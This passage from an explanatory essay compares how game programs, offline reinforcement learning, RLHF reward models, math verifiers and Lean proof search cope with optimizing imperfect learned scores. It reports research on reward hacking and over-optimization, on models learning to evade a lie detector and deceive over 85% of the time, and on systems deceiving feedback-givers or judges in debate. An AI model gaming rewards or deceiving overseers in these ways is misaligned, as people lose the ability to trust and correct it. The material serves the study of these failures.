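where u estimates the model's error for that situation and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one plan promises a reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another promises 14 with an uncertainty of 6. With λ = 1, the first is worth 9 and the second 8, so the agent chooses the first. Unlike the correction for the 30 equally uncertain moves, this one changes the choice.

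If u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its penalized return in the model. In practice, nobody can guarantee that u is never smaller than the error. Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble. If all the models predict small standard deviations where their predictions are wrong, the agent receives only a small penalty for exploiting those errors.

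One test used recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead and asked for a policy that runs at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run scored 2,312 on the new task. A policy trained in the model scored 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs. The exception was a dataset for the hopping robot that included expert play, where the penalty cut the score from 56 to 24. Imitating the recordings scored 112 there, so both versions made poor use of good data.

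*MOReL* (2020) instead classifies each combination of situation and action as known or unknown, and any unknown one sends the simulated agent to a final state with a low reward. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that in practice, a combination counts as unknown if two models in an ensemble disagree by more than a set amount about what happens next. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps through unfamiliar situations to reach familiar ones.

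Both ideas are still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters a poorly known region, but without the large negative reward that MOReL often adds. Ending the rollout discourages the agent from entering such a region only if the agent would have expected more reward from continuing.

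### Overrated values in newer planners

TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, combines a learned model with a value network. Before each action, it samples many short action sequences, some from a policy network and some at random. It scores each sequence by adding the model's predicted rewards to the value network's estimate of the rewards after the sequence ends.

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that TD-MPC2 overestimates values, mildly in tasks with few joints to control and enormously in tasks with many, such as making a humanoid robot run. In these harder tasks, the estimates tended not to converge on the true values during training, and TD-MPC2 often failed to learn good behaviour. The paper also proves that errors in the model and in the values affect planning separately, so a better model alone wouldn't solve the problem.

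*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) traces inaccurate value estimates to a mismatch between two policies. The value network learns how well the policy network would do on its own, but the planner chooses the actions and usually does much better. AlphaZero largely avoids this mismatch because it learns both its values and its priors from games played with search.

Learned values can also be too low, as TD-MPC2's were in the tests of *Dream-MPC* (2026). When TD-MPC2 trained without its planner, it predicted almost the same low value for every attempt. The errors were much smaller when the planner chose actions during training, probably because the planner's random samples led the agent to situations that the policy network would have missed. Here too, planning corrected errors more than it exploited them, as long as the agent could act on its plans and learn from the results.

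Developers have also begun to train agents inside environments simulated by large generative models. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that these simulations can look convincing while breaking the laws of the environments they imitate, and that their errors compound over long rollouts. An agent would have to decide when to stop relying on the model and check the real environment, which current agents rarely do well. When the model also judges whether the agent has succeeded, the agent has an incentive to exploit errors in those judgments too.

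## Whether the robustness carries over to learned reward models

Developers of language models also optimize against a learned score. It usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They then adjust the network so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula

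P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

where r is an answer's score. This is the Elo formula on another scale, with one unit of score worth about 174 Elo points.

In best-of-n sampling, a finished language model writes n answers and a program returns the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to write answers that score higher. Either method could favour answers that the reward model overrates.

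### The case for optimism

Go and chess programs show that strong selection against an imperfect score does not always end badly, and some researchers hope to build on this. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) notes that people have often compared AlphaGo Zero to iterated distillation and amplification. In that proposal, a model gets extra time or copies of itself to consult, and developers train its successor to give the resulting answers directly, much as AlphaGo Zero trains its priors on search results. AlexMennen cautions that people often measure a Go program's success by ability alone and don't ask separately whether it is pursuing the right goal.

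David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn mainly from experience. They propose that the reward function should adapt when people show signs of concern, so that developers can correct mistakes gradually. The reply *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts their forecast of superhuman ability but strongly disputes that people could reliably steer such agents under their plan.

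Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, bases his optimism on language models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that models have become better at following their developers' intent as developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning. He has seen models exploit flaws in their rewards (reward hacking), but far less than he expected. He says he is fairly convinced, though not fully.

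One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is a 2025 experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave. They used a lie detector based on a language model's internal activity to help train a reward model, then optimized the language model against that reward model. He reports that the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, although the detector stayed fixed. But Cundy and Gleave also found settings in which models learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. Models became honest when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong penalty kept them close to their original behaviour.

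### The reply

Gleave also worked on the attacks against KataGo, and he and his colleagues at FAR.AI draw a pessimistic conclusion from them in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many safety proposals use a helper network, such as a reward model, to train or check a main system. If the helper has blind spots, the main system can score well by exploiting them. Gleave and his colleagues chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, but the attacks still succeeded.

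Gleave and colleagues rate reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high risk, because the training directly rewards the main system for exploiting the reward model. They rate imitating human examples as low to medium risk, because the system gains nothing from fooling another model, though it will struggle to exceed human ability. Tools that developers use only to inspect a system get the same rating. Developers can still select for systems that fool these tools, for instance by abandoning a training run whenever an inspection goes badly. Gleave and colleagues describe all these ratings as subjective.

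In the forum thread *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?*, contributors disagree about search. One describes an agent much like MuZero and argues that its tree search amounts to searching for situations that the value network overrates.

Another contributor disagrees, arguing that people don't plan by looking for whatever would fool their own judgment. Suppose an agent has learned to value diamonds but would mistake some fakes for real ones. Its training rewarded thoughts about geology and mining, so it has no particular reason to look for a convincing fake. The critic replies that fakes that were impossible during training may be possible in a new environment, and that the search will cover plans to make them like any other plans.

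KataGo's ordinary games give some support to the view that the robustness carries over. Its network overrates large loops of stones, but with search it seldom builds them unless an opponent provokes it. Training against a reward model, however, can exploit a flaw without any agent looking for one. As Gleave and colleagues point out, the adversary may simply be gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. If the reward model mistakenly gives an answer a high score, training makes similar answers more likely.

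Best-of-n sampling resembles KataGo's own search, which compares a limited number of options that the same system proposes. RLHF against a fixed reward model is closer to training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, because both can make millions of attempts and build on each success.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimization, the developer's goal and the score will probably come to conflict by default, and that nobody can tell in advance where the conflict will begin. The Elo curves of game programs show that this conflict doesn't always appear within the range people have tested, so whether the forecast holds for a reward model depends on which of the protections in games it shares.

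### Comparing the protections

In games, the true outcome is easy to check. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the AI researcher Anca Dragan recalls watching from her lab at Berkeley as AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. She was impressed but worried, because although a winning Go board can be defined precisely, it was unclear how to aim such a powerful optimizer at people's real-world goals. A reward model learns from human preferences, which are expensive to collect and can be wrong.

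Even in Go, programmers had to simplify the goal to make it exact. In the interview *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Jang explains that human players finish a game by agreeing on who controls each area. Programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules instead because a computer can apply them without judgment.

As a game search grows, it also relies less on the value network, because more of its lines reach the end of the game, where the rules decide the result. With unlimited time, it would follow every line to the end, and the network's errors would no longer matter. A search over answers has no rules to decide the result, so with unlimited time it would find the answer that the reward model scores highest, whether or not that answer is good.

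A single answer also faces no opponent, so if a reward model overrates a confident but false explanation, nothing in the selection process refutes it. Some researchers propose supplying an opponent through debate, in which two models argue and a judge picks the winner. A debater can point out an error that the judge would have missed, but the judge still has to recognise which side is right. Gleave and colleagues rate debate as high risk too, because a system may find arguments that fool both the human and the models assisting them.

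Developers can retrain a reward model on the answers that optimization finds, as self-play retrains a value network. But each correction needs new human judgments, and Gleave and colleagues warn that the system being optimized may find flaws faster than people can correct them. The system may also learn to deceive the people giving feedback. If those people overrate the same answers as the reward model, retraining reinforces the mistake, as self-play does when both sides misjudge a group of stones.

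The critic and the optimist in the forum thread disagreed about whether retraining would remove an agent's tendency to exploit flaws in its value function. The critic imagined an agent that finds a flaw about every 100 training steps, which human feedback then takes 50 steps to correct. Each correction repairs the value function, but until then the agent earns rewards for its habit of trying odd tricks. The optimist replied that habits that actually achieve the goal earn rewards all the time, so they should become stronger than the habit of trying tricks. Both agreed that the value function should keep learning along with the rest of the agent.

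RLHF does have a counterpart to the policy prior. Developers usually maximize

average score − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model after it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose normal answers score 0, but the reward model gives 10 to a nonsensical answer whose original probability is one in a million. If the KL penalty has coefficient β = 1, the trained model gives the nonsensical answer about 2% of the time, but at β = 0.5 this rises to 99.8%. The penalty doesn't fade as training continues, whereas the prior's influence in PUCT fades as the search grows. However, a strong penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of good but unusual answers.

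The benefit of exact rules carries over only in part. When a language model adds a word, the new text is known exactly, so a search over text doesn't face MuZero's problem of relying on predicted positions. But people often care about what happens after they read the text, such as whether medical advice works, and the reward model can only estimate that from the words.

Go has other advantages that many tasks lack. Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and that robustness need not conflict with ordinary strength, since a robust program is one that keeps winning. Yet extra training protected KataGo against known attacks but not new ones, and *Beyond the Board* suggests that robustness will be even harder to achieve in more complicated real-world settings.

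### Reward model over-optimization

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when optimization continues for too long, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

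They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gain in true reward, R, closely followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). Roughly, α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization lowers it. In both cases, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. One might have expected the same curve for search in chess and Go.

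The formulas also give the best stopping point, which is d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = 2.5. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to about 1,400 answers. The whole gain would disappear at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n sampling moves away from the original model slowly because it can make any given answer at most n times as likely, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

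Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better results. A KL penalty helped little in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. But the true judge was itself a network, so the curves show how answers exploit the differences between two networks, which may not match the differences between a network and people. Gao and colleagues also kept each small reward model fixed, so it never learned from the answers that exploited it.

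In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can suffer from reward hacking when n is large. Their alternative limits how far selection can favour answers that the original model was unlikely to give, and its results do not get worse as n grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautious the selection is for each request, relying less on high scores when their distribution has a heavy tail.

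### Penalties, ensembles and retraining

How well a KL penalty works also depends on the tail of the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some models can obtain an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

A penalty can fail in this way because very rare behaviour barely increases it. Suppose a model originally has a one in a trillion chance of giving an answer that scores a million, and training raises that chance to one in 100,000. Its average score rises by 10, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015. It is no more useful than before, since 99.999% of its answers are unchanged. With light-tailed errors, an answer this rare might score only about 28, and the same change would add less than 0.0003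 to the average.

Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, which may help explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier-tailed errors.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them score it highly. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 using a setup like Gao's, but with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. Using the lowest score in the ensemble almost eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning it reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking because their members sometimes made the same mistakes. Ensembles of learned dynamics models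 have the same weakness.

Retraining the reward model comes closest to what self-play does. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi repeatedly collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model and optimized the language model again. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward model came closer to the true judge, although the gains also became smaller. Starting each round from the original language model was safest. With other starting points, models often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

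These results suggest that a fixed reward model makes the problem worse, and that retraining it restores part of the protection found in games. But the experiments again used a network's scores as the ground truth. Those scores were always available and consistent, unlike the judgments of people assessing difficult work.

### Tree search with learned verifiers

A learned score can also guide a search for the steps of a solution. For math problems, researchers often use a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final answer. The search then extends the highest-scoring partial solutions and drops the rest.

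*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested search guided by learned verifiers on school-level and competition math problems, using two language models. Guided search beat independent sampling when the number of attempts was small, but its advantage shrank and eventually reversed as the number grew. The verifiers sometimes ranked wrong steps above right ones, so the search discarded every path that led to a correct solution. These failures were worse on hard problems and on types of problems that the verifiers had not been trained on.

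Such losses add up over a long solution. If the search has a 95% chance of keeping a correct path at each step, it has only a 36% chance of still having one after 20 steps. Independent sampling doesn't discard partial solutions. An AlphaZero-style search lies between the two, because it can return to a neglected move when the alternatives start to look worse.

Charlie Snell and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024. With a small budget, guided search outperformed best-of-n sampling, but larger budgets reduced or reversed the advantage. On easy problems, more search could lower accuracy. Some of the solutions the search chose ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long, which suggests it was exploiting the verifier. On problems of medium difficulty, guided search continued to help.

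While developing R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, DeepSeek tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search and gave up on them. It found that using a learned reward model in large-scale training led to reward hacking. Tree search was difficult because there are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and DeepSeek struggled to train a good enough value model to guide the search. It instead trained R1's reasoning mainly with rewards based on fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program on tests.

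This gave up the step-by-step guidance that game search provides. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, points out that AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move. Simple reinforcement learning on a language model has to identify which of perhaps 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) led to the right answer. A reliable process reward model could supply guidance similar to search, but an unreliable one passes on its errors at every step.

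### Proof search with a checker

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A learned network proposes the next step and estimates how far the proof is from completion, and a large tree search modelled on AlphaZero decides which lines to explore. Lean carries out each step and returns what remains to be proved.

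If the network overrates a hopeless line, the program wastes time on it but doesn't return a false proof, because Lean accepts only valid ones. If a search produces a million failed attempts and one valid proof, Lean identifies the valid proof regardless of the network's scores. Choosing the attempt that a reward model scored highest would return a failure if even one failure scored above the valid proof.

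DeepMind's team translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, many of them variants of the same problem, and had AlphaProof try to prove or disprove them. Inaccurate translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them. The team then trained the network on the results, as in self-play.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. It spent two to three days on each, partly generating variations of the problem and training on them. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard. In 2025, Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic that also combines Lean with a learned search, solved five of that year's six problems.

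AlphaProof has no opponent, but when a step splits a problem into several parts, the program has to prove every one. A single impossible part therefore exposes an overrated line, much as an opponent's reply can in Go or chess. A reward model, by contrast, can score an answer highly despite a fatal flaw.

The effect of a network's errors depends heavily on what decides success. Proof search and best-of-n sampling both use imperfect networks to choose among many possible steps. In proof search, the network's scores only direct the effort, and Lean checks the final proof. In best-of-n sampling, the learned verifier's score also determines which answer is selected, so a larger search gives its errors more chances to affect the result. Chess and Go programs are in between, because they usually have to choose a move before their search reaches the end of the game, but the rules determine the results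 of training games and matches.

An exact check guarantees only the property it tests. A program can pass all its tests by recognising the test cases, without solving the general problem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.
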